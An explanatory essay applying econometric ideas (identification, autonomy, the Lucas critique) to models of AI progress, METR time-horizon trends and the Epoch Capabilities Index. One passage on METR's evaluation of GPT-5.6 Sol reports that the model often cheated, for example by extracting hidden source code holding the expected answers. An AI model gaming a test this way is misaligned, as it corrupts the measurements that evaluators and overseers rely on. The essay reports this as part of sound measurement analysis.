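# Can stable structural models of AI progress support forecasting and policy evaluation?

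## What makes a model structural, and why policy needs one

A structural model of AI progress is a small system of equations that connects the inputs of AI development, mainly computing power and research work, to the abilities of the resulting AI systems. The form comes from economics, where researchers have built such systems since the late 1930s to forecast output and prices and to estimate the effects of a tax or a change in interest rates. AI forecasters similarly want to predict when AI systems will manage some task and estimate how far a policy, such as a limit on computing power, would move that date. A model that forecasts well can still be useless for evaluating policy. Economists took several decades to work out why, and most of their vocabulary applies to AI unchanged.

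### The quantities in the models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model. Developers also find better methods over time, so reaching a given level of capability takes fewer operations than it once did. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures this improvement, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach that level, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who uses ten times as many operations, with methods four times as efficient, raises effective compute 40-fold.

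A common measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per AI model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The last quantity is research effort, which drives algorithmic efficiency. It consists of the work of researchers and engineers and, in some models, experimental compute, which is the computing power a laboratory uses for research runs that do not produce the released AI model.

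An equation relating such quantities can be structural or reduced-form. A structural equation describes a mechanism that should keep operating when another part of the system, such as a policy, changes. A reduced-form equation describes a statistical pattern in observed quantities without identifying the mechanism that produced it. For example, "scores have risen by so many points a year" is reduced-form, while "a tenfold increase in effective compute adds so many points" may be structural. The second is structural only if it would still hold after a change such as a law restricting data centre construction, and a close fit to past scores cannot establish that.

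### Two models with the same history

Suppose that a capability score has risen by exactly 15 points a year for as long as anyone has kept records, and that training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year at a constant rate. Let S be the score, C the training compute relative to its starting level, and t the number of years since the start. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, and some further points arrive each year whatever happens to compute, then

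S = S₀ + a · log₁₀ C + b · t

where S₀ is the starting score, a is the number of points per tenfold increase in compute, and b is the number of points per year that come with the passage of time. Growth of 4.5-fold raises log₁₀ C by 0.653 a year, so the score gains 0.653a + b points a year.

Model X attributes the whole gain to compute. It sets b to zero, which makes a about 23. Model Y attributes half the gain to compute and half to the passage of time, so that a is about 11.5 and b is 7.5. Both models reproduce every score in the record exactly, and so does any other pair of values for which 0.653a + b equals 15. X and Y also make identical forecasts for as long as compute keeps to its old path. They part company once it leaves that path:

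| Yearly growth of training compute | Yearly gain in model X | Yearly gain in model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold, as before | 15 points | 15 points |
| 2-fold | 6.9 points | 11.0 points |
| None (compute frozen) | 0 points | 7.5 points |

Economists call models observationally equivalent when they fit the same history equally well. A parameter is identified if the available data could in principle single out its value. *Macroeconomics and Reality* (Christopher Sims, 1980) gives the usual formal definition, under which a model is identified if different parameter values always imply observably different behaviour. In the example, the data identify the sum 0.653a + b but not a or b separately. Neither better measurement nor another century of records at the same growth rate would help, because log₁₀ C rises linearly with t, so their effects can't be separated.

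A single year in which compute only doubled would do more to distinguish models X and Y than that century. Model X implies a gain of about 7 points for such a year, and model Y a gain of 11. Even then, the answer could stay uncertain, because real scores are noisy and whatever slowed compute that year may have slowed other things too. These problems of precision and confounding are in addition to the identification problem.

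### Relations that survive a change elsewhere

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo described the difficulty in 1944 with the example of a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. That relation is good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it depends on many other relations and may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, by contrast, hold for one part of the car whatever happens in the others. Haavelmo called such relations autonomous, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. He called a relation confluent if it results from combining several others, and a confluent relation can never be more autonomous than the relations it combines.

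The wider the range of changes a relation would survive, the more autonomous it is. An equation with little autonomy can still hold for twenty years if nothing disturbs the conditions behind it. Haavelmo worked through a case very close to that of models X and Y. If all the outside variables in a system happen to follow regular paths through time, an economist can write many equations that give the outcome as a function of one variable or another, and all of them will fit. But these equations hold only while the variables stay on their paths, so none of them can be used to predict what happens when somebody pushes one variable off its path.

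Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's potential influence from its factual influence. A factor has potential influence if changing it would change the outcome, but it has factual influence in a particular data set only if it also changed there. For example, the supply of electricity to data centres could have had a large potential influence on AI in some period but no visible effect on the scores, because developers always had enough of it. A modeller who drops such a factor for lack of statistical effect gets a simpler equation that fits the data just as well but fails when the factor changes. Economists call a change in a relation's parameters at some date a structural break, and Haavelmo argued that many apparent breaks come from a theory that its users had simplified too far. He saw no purely logical procedure for telling autonomous relations from confluent ones, so the choice requires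 knowledge of how the system works.

Policy invariance applies the same idea to a single parameter, which is policy-invariant if it does not change when the policy under study changes. In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one econometrician explained this in terms of probability. Past data and data from a future economic regime may follow different probability laws, but those laws may share a parameter that links them. The average value of one variable for a given value of another may change between regimes, because it depends on which law holds.

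Researchers can often evaluate a policy without first estimating a complete structural model. In 1953, the economist Jacob Marschak noted that answering many policy questions requires only some combination of the structural parameters, and a combination is often much easier to identify than each parameter separately.

A company planning for compute to keep growing 4.5-fold a year needs the sum 0.653a + b, which can be estimated from the data. An analyst evaluating a policy that halves both the growth of compute and the yearly contribution of everything else doesn't need to choose between models X and Y, because the gain falls to 7.5 points in both. But predicting the effect of a freeze on compute that leaves everything else unchanged requires b by itself, and the two models give different answers.

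### The Lucas critique

The pedal relation fails when a part of the car changes. Relations in an economy can also fail because people notice a policy and adjust to it. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that the large econometric models of the time were well designed for short-term forecasting but could, in principle, provide no useful information about the consequences of alternative policies. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Its best-known example is the Phillips curve, the historical pattern in which high inflation accompanies low unemployment and high output.

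Lucas imagined producers in many separate markets. Each of them sees the price of their own product and cannot directly see the general price level. When that price rises, demand may have shifted towards the product, which is a reason to produce more. Or all prices may be rising together, which is no reason at all. The producers cannot tell, so they attribute part of the rise to each cause, in proportions that depend on how variable each has been. Adding up over all markets gives, in simplified form,

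output − normal output = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

The factor k is larger when producers respond strongly to a rise in their own relative price. It is smaller when general inflation has been erratic, because producers then attribute more of any price rise to inflation.

Suppose k is 0.5 and inflation varies around 2 percent, which is what everybody expects. Output is 1 percent above normal in a year of 4 percent inflation and 1 percent below normal in a year of zero inflation. An economist who plots output against inflation for these years finds a stable line. A government that assumes the line will hold, and keeps inflation at 6 percent, expects output 2 percent above normal. It gets this at most temporarily, because once producers expect 6 percent inflation, the term in brackets is zero and output returns to normal. The economist estimated the slope correctly, but the line's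 position depended on expected inflation, which the policy changed. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, k falls and the slope changes too.

Lucas's example of an investment tax credit, a tax reduction for firms that buy equipment, shows how large the error can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits assuming that firms regard each change as permanent. Lucas calculated the effect if firms know that the credit comes and goes, on average lasting one year and then disappearing for five. Firms then hurry to invest while it lasts, and the effect on the capital they want to hold is about 4.5 times as large as under Hall and Jorgenson's assumption, or somewhat less after allowing for delays in investment. Developers' response to a limit on AI training could also depend on how long they expect it to last. They may train their largest models early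 if they see a permanent limit coming, or wait if they expect a limit to lapse. A parameter estimated from years without any limit doesn't reflect either reaction.

Lucas attributed the models' good forecasts, despite their unsound structure, to what forecasters did in practice. Forecasters re-estimated their equations often, adjusted the constants whenever recent errors ran in one direction, and rarely checked the equations against data from 1929 to 1946, although these were easy to obtain. These habits keep a forecast close to the latest data even while the parameters drift. They work for the next few quarters but give no assurance that the model can predict the effects of a new policy.

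Lucas's conclusion left some room for policy analysis. If a government follows a rule that the public knows and understands, an economist can hope to estimate how behaviour depends on the rule, and so predict the response to a different rule. Lucas saw no such prospect for a string of improvised and unannounced decisions. He credited Marschak, among others, with anticipating his criticism.

The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect parameters to change when policy changes, but how much they change in a given case has to be measured. Olivier Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* examines the effects of the Federal Reserve's change of policy in October 1979. It finds little evidence of a direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence of a direct effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. These mixed results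 are a reason not to assume, without measurement, that a policy will or won't shift the parameters in a model of AI progress.

### The credibility of the restrictions

An obvious response to Lucas is to model what people want, what they expect and what technology allows. But these deeper models have more parameters to estimate from the same historical data. Economists compensate with identifying restrictions, which are assumptions that rule out some possibilities in advance. A typical restriction is that weather affects the supply of a crop but not the demand for it. When a bad harvest reduces supply, the resulting prices and quantities then trace out the unchanged demand curve.

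Sims thought that most restrictions of this sort in the large models were false, and called the identification that rested on them incredible. In his counterexample, American coffee consumers who read about a frost in Brazil may stock up before the price rises, in which case the weather in Brazil shifts demand as well as supply. Expectations make identification harder still. A firm hires according to the demand it expects, so if expected demand never changes, economists cannot learn from the firm's records how it would respond to a different outlook. Sims (1982) later explained that the restrictions were mainly simplifications, which economists had chosen so that they did not conflict with the data. Such simplifications can help a forecasting model, but they cannot identify anything, because they are not knowledge that anyone had before looking at the data.

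Model X contains a restriction of this type. Setting b to zero identifies a, at about 23 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the model fits the data perfectly. However, all the information that separates X from Y comes from that assumption. For any model of AI progress, a reader can ask which numbers were determined by the data and which were supplied by the modeller.

Sims proposed vector autoregressions to replace models with doubtful restrictions (Christiano, 2012). In a vector autoregression, each variable depends on the past values of all the variables, with as little theory as possible. Leamer (1985) assumed that these models could be very useful for forecasting. He also observed that their advocates drew causal conclusions after disclaiming much economic theory. For example, they concluded that a rule making the money supply more predictable would have had little real effect.

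Sims defined a structure as something that stays fixed when a policy changes, so a reduced-form relation can sometimes qualify. For example, if a sales tax has existed for years and has often changed for reasons unrelated to the market, an analyst can predict the effect of raising it from past responses alone. If the market has never had such a tax, the analyst needs to know the supply and demand curves separately. Sims added that most practical policy consists of choosing the next step under an existing rule, and that Lucas's objection applies with full force only when the rule itself changes. A moderate rise in chip prices, of a size AI developers have faced before, resembles an increase in the existing tax, while a binding cap on training compute would be much closer to introducing a new one.

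### Fitting, forecasting and intervening

Users may therefore want a model of AI progress to fit the past, to forecast well while conditions stay the same, and to predict the effect of an intervention. A model that does one of these may not do the others. Models X and Y both fit the past and forecast correctly under unchanged growth, but at most one of them is right about a freeze. The forecasters Lucas described predicted the next few quarters well with equations they seldom tested on older data. A model can also predict the effect of an intervention correctly but forecast badly. If it has the correct value of *a*, it will predict how much a cut in compute would reduce progress, even if it badly misjudges how much developers will spend on compute next year.

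Some interventions demand more of a model than others. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023) distinguishes between carrying a result from one environment to another and forecasting the effects of an untried intervention. The second task requires a structural model with ingredients that past data do not contain. The alternative the paper mentions is a demonstration programme, in which the authorities implement the policy and measure what happens.

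### An equation for ideas

Model Y has an evident weakness. Half of its progress comes from the passage of time, and time is not a mechanism. Better training methods exist because people looked for them, often with experiments that themselves needed chips, so a freeze on compute could reduce b as well. Most structural models of AI progress replace the time trend with an equation that the American economist Charles Jones introduced in the 1990s to describe how an economy produces ideas:

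dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · R^λ

A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology they make possible. In models of AI, it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. dA/dt is the speed at which A increases, R is research effort, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

The exponent λ is an elasticity. It is the percentage change in the speed of progress caused by a one percent change in research effort, with other inputs held fixed. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort at a given time less than doubles the speed, for instance because several teams pursue the same idea.

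The exponent β describes how past progress affects further progress. Its role is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(−β) · R^λ

If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, and constant research effort produces slower and slower proportional growth. If β is zero, constant effort sustains constant growth. If β is below zero, each advance makes the next one easier, and growth speeds up under constant effort. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 1, quadrupling research effort doubles the growth rate of A, but by the time A has doubled, the growth rate has fallen back to its original level.

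This equation can change the predicted effect of the freeze. Suppose that the score depends on effective compute, and that the 7.5 points a year that model Y attributes to time come from algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency must then be growing 4.5-fold a year, as fast as training compute, and effective compute about 20-fold. Suppose also that when training compute is frozen, research effort stops growing on the same day because laboratories can't get more chips for experiments. With β equal to 1, the score gains about 4.6 points in the first year and 2.3 in the second, whereas model Y predicts 7.5 in each. If research effort instead depends only on people and keeps growing at its old rate, the score continues to gain 7.5 points a year. The size of the loss therefore depends on β and on whether R includes experimental compute. It is hard to estimate β from a history of steady growth,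 because A then grows λ/β times as fast as R and we can estimate only that ratio.

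## The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known forecast of AI progress is a straight line through test results from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation. The horizontal axis shows each AI model's release date, and the vertical axis shows, on a logarithmic scale, the length of software task that the model can complete. The line is a purely reduced-form relation, with no equation for ideas, research effort or compute.

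### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with a set of 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a Python tool for testing trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled programmers and other specialists made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, and the researchers estimated it for the 21 tasks without such times. Each AI model made about eight attempts at every task, each scored automatically as a success or a failure.

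For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve that relates the probability of success p to the length of the task t:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The fitted parameters are h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the equation simplifies to p = h / (h + t), and a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long the tasks take humans, and the AI's own working time is usually several times shorter.

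The trend comes from a second regression, of the logarithm of the horizon on the release date:

log h = α + δ · (release date)

The doubling time is log 2 divided by δ. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days for frontier models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Over that period, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They extended the trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

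The researchers trusted the slope more than any single horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error in all the horizons is only 3.3 doublings, so it would shift the forecast date by less than two years at this pace. An error in the slope matters more because its effect grows with every year of the forecast.

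### How the pace depends on the window

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. It kept the old values for models from before 2023. The doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

A forecaster who starts from a horizon h₀ and assumes a doubling time of D days predicts a horizon of h₀ · 2^(T/D) after T days. The table applies this formula to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR's January estimate of its horizon was 320 minutes.

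| Models behind the fit | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 12-fold | 61 hours | 2.8 years |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 250 hours | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours | 1.2 years |

Extrapolated two years ahead, the January fits give task lengths from less than half a working month to nearly ten months. Sampling error produces a smaller spread than this. For the fit since 2023, the confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of between 23-fold and 113-fold over two years. The other two January fits imply growth outside that range.

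Some of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days from 2023 onward and 109 days from 2024 onward. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The unit of measurement may also contribute. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) instead fits a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold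 increases.

Frontier models crossed much of this flat stretch in 2024. METR's estimate on the new suite rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May to about 40 minutes for o1 in December. A trend measured from 2024 onward therefore starts with growth that may reflect a modest gain in ability. But growth stayed fast beyond the flat stretch. The estimate rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days.

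The trend may also have had a structural break around the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024. Forecasters should discard the earlier data only if they believe the change was a structural break rather than a temporary burst. The regression can't show which it was, because it has no term for whatever caused the change.

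The next results were evidence against the slowest rate, a doubling every 207 days. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, that rate predicts about 3.4 hours a year later. In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. Doubling times of 131 and 89 days predict about 7 and 17 hours, both inside the interval. This is a lenient test of the faster rates, since METR had fitted them partly to models from the same year.

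### Exponential or sigmoid

All of these forecasts assume that the horizon keeps growing exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the data supported a plateau about equally well. They took METR's original estimates for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and then levels off:

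h = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

γ is the ceiling. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where it has reached half of γ, and the fit put that point at 6 June 2025. METR's original estimates for the frontier models on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. Half the ceiling was thus around 100 minutes, and the ceiling itself between three and four hours.

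The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the sigmoid was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, so the latest models largely determined its shape and GPT-2's two-second task length had little effect. METR's regression minimised errors in the logarithm of task length, where doubling from 2 to 4 seconds matters as much as doubling from 2 to 4 hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

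Horizon estimates soon exceeded the simple sigmoid's ceiling, and the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three times as high. The change of task suite explains part of the gap, since it had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives a little over five hours, which is less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6 but just inside its wide confidence interval. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of roughly 16 hours.

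The difficulty of separating the two shapes follows from their equations. Let E be the value on an exponential curve at some date. A sigmoid that starts out along this exponential and has a ceiling L is then

h = E / (1 + E/L)

and it falls short of the exponential by the fraction

(E − h) / E = h / L

A sigmoid is therefore 1 percent below the exponential when it has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, 10 percent below at a tenth of the ceiling, and 50 percent below at the inflection point. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so a single measured horizon may not distinguish the two curves until the inflection point. Measurements of a series of models can distinguish them somewhat earlier, because errors shared by all the models cancel out in the trend. Long before the inflection point, however, the data identify the exponential E but not the ceiling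 L, because any sufficiently high ceiling fits.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the running record of its estimates, gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic trend: when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, including one of three or four hours, but it does not show that there is no ceiling.

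Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with separate curves for two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

The term b is the ability of the base model, and r is the contribution of reasoning training, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own sigmoid over time. The fit put the inflection point of b at 21 November 2024 and the inflection point of r at 6 June 2026. In this model, reasoning took over as the source of growth when improvements in base models began to slow. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so it would be hard to tell from earlier results which of the two is right.

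A theorem generalises the idea to several technologies that multiply one another's effects and pass their inflection points at regular intervals. During that period, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that have not yet passed their inflection points. Growth slows as the technologies level off one by one, and it stays exponential only if new ones keep replacing them. Extending METR's line therefore means predicting that new technologies will keep arriving at regular intervals. Haavelmo's term for such a relationship is "confluent", meaning that it holds only while the conditions behind it persist.

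Later evidence supports continued growth, at least for some tasks. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings are evidence against a general plateau in mid-2026, but they do not establish an exponential trend for work whose quality a program cannot check.

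### The limits of the measurements

METR's estimates have become less certain as models have approached the end of its task suite, because when a model solves nearly every task, the results set a lower limit on its time horizon but no clear upper limit. The January suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. Tasks had already been scarce at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 in the one-to-four-hour range that frontier models moved through in 2025. By February 2026, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

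As a result, choices about the curve now matter more. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure, which had penalised large values of β and so made every curve too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier ones less. This implies that the January doubling times were too short, but only slightly, because a 20 percent reduction removes about a third of a doubling and the horizon doubled about six times between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5.

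METR also tested how much its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depended on other choices. Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered the estimate to 9 hours, even though it improved the model's record. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and without them it could fall more steeply. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to about 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning research tasks. Errors in the human times may bias the estimate upwards by about a further 30 percent, but the analysis was consistent with anything from no bias to 60 percent.

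The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a single decision can matter. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) obtained three very different horizons, depending on how it treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
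| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The lowest and highest readings are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at one doubling every 89 days. METR considered none of them robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That may well be right, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result can't independently test the trend.

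Forecasting the horizon accurately is also different from forecasting what AI can do at work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI results were in line with the contractors' times. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolated horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations were 33 times the task length he derived for OpenAI and 41 times the one he derived for Google. The comparison mixes different tasks and ways of judging success, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself. Even so, the gap is large enough that a 16-hour horizon can't safely be read as 16 hours of an experienced employee's work.

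### What happens under a new policy

The only input to METR's trend regression is the release date. A cap on training compute, a rise in chip prices or a large subsidy for research would therefore not change its forecast. The regression's slope combines the effects of everything that has grown, including training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the software tools around the models. The sum 0.653a + b in models X and Y was a slope of the same kind.

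Simple trends like this can last a long time while their causes continue. Gordon Moore's prediction of regular doublings in the number of components on a chip held up for more than 50 years, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express.

How much a compute cap would slow progress depends on what is driving the trend. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that the graph doesn't show what caused the improvements. He attributes much of the recent advance to tools such as code interpreters and verification software, and less to larger models. If he is right, a cap on training compute would slow progress less than if larger training runs had produced most of the gain. The causes can also change over time. METR attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in research, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as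 the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. To predict the effect of a compute cap, a forecaster has to add an equation that links compute to the horizon.

Lucas's objection also applies, because developers know about the trend and act on it. The Indian Express describes companies competing for higher time-horizon scores, and investment of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres and chips in the hope of continuing the rise. The past slope partly reflects what these companies expected to earn from more capable models. If a licensing law made such models less profitable, companies might invest less or shift their spending from training to tools, and a regression on dates has no term for either response.

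## Splitting capability gains between compute and algorithms

A regression of capability on release date gives one slope that combines all sources of improvement. To divide that slope between more compute and better algorithms, an analyst needs each AI model's capability, training compute and release date. Developers publish the release date but often keep the training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Capability is hard to track over long periods because most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100 percent, so no single benchmark can show a long trend.

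### One score from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the short life of benchmarks by joining many of them together, and their method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that an AI model's expected score p on a benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

p = σ(α · (S − D))

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR fits to task lengths. S is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, meaning the capability needed to score 50 percent, and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

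Ho and colleagues used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the values of S, D and α that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Many models have results on several benchmarks, and these overlaps connect old, easy benchmarks to recent ones on which early models would score zero. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks to keep these connections strong.

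Epoch AI now computes the index from 41 benchmarks, using a Bayesian version of the method that gives each model a range of plausible scores as well as an average. Neither version uses release dates or training compute, so neither builds in a trend over time or a link with compute.

A single number leaves out some differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's models did the reverse. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. A benchmark split into two similar halves would also count twice. Even so, the trend doesn't depend much on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their original scale. When they randomly dropped some benchmarks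 and repeated the fit 100 times, 95 percent of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

### An arbitrary zero and unit

If we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, each difference S − D stays the same, and so does every predicted score. The predictions also stay the same if we halve all the capabilities and difficulties and double all the slopes. We therefore can't determine the scale's zero or unit from the data and have to choose them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

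These two anchors allow a rough conversion between the scales. On the original scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.97. The 20 ECI points between them therefore equal 0.68 units, which makes one unit about 29 points. If the anchor is instead the June 2024 version, which scored 1.81, one unit is about 24 points. The frontier's gain of 0.55 units a year is then about 13 to 16 ECI points a year.

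An ordinary elasticity of the ECI score is meaningless because it depends on where the scale's zero is set. If a 1 percent increase in training compute adds 0.065 ECI points, GPT-5's score of 150 rises by 0.043 percent, so the elasticity is 0.043. If Epoch AI had instead put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 20, the same improvement would give GPT-5 an elasticity of 0.32, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's elasticity would be undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

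Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid this problem by measuring capability as the exponential of the ECI. Adding a constant to every ECI score then multiplies every capability by the same factor, so percentage changes stay the same. The elasticity equals the number of ECI points gained per unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute, which is a 2.7-fold increase. They put it at about 6.5, or about 15 points per tenfold increase.

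The elasticity still depends on the unit. If Epoch AI had placed its anchors 40 points apart instead of 20, the elasticity would be 13, even though AI itself would be no different. The 6.5 is therefore useful only when combined with another quantity measured per ECI point, so that the unit cancels, as in calculations of whether AI improvement can sustain itself. Epoch AI similarly advises that the absolute slope of a trend in the index is meaningless, but that a change in the slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down.

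### Algorithmic progress as a residual

The rate of algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, doesn't suffer from this problem, because its unit is operations rather than points. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues combined their capability scores with training compute in the equation

S = k · ln C + q

C is training compute, and k is the number of units of capability that a model gains for each unit of ln C. The remaining term, q, stands for algorithmic quality. If q rises by Δq in a year while k stays the same, a developer can reach an unchanged S with less compute. Setting the old and new values of S equal gives

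ln(C_old / C_new) = Δq / k

so the compute requirement falls by a factor of exp(Δq / k). Both Δq and k are in units of capability, and the unit cancels.

To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms or data. They found three suitable families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, each with four models. The slope of capability against ln C averaged 0.168. Using this value for k, and excluding models known to be distilled (trained on the outputs of a larger model), they found that q rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

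This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on which model family is used to set the slope k. The first LLaMA family gives 5-fold a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4-fold and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold. Including sampling error, the estimates range from no progress to 50-fold a year. The LLaMA 3.1 estimate is high because its slope is only 0.12. A low slope leaves more of the capability gain unexplained by compute, and the formula then divides that larger remainder by the low slope. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope but found no good reason to exclude it.

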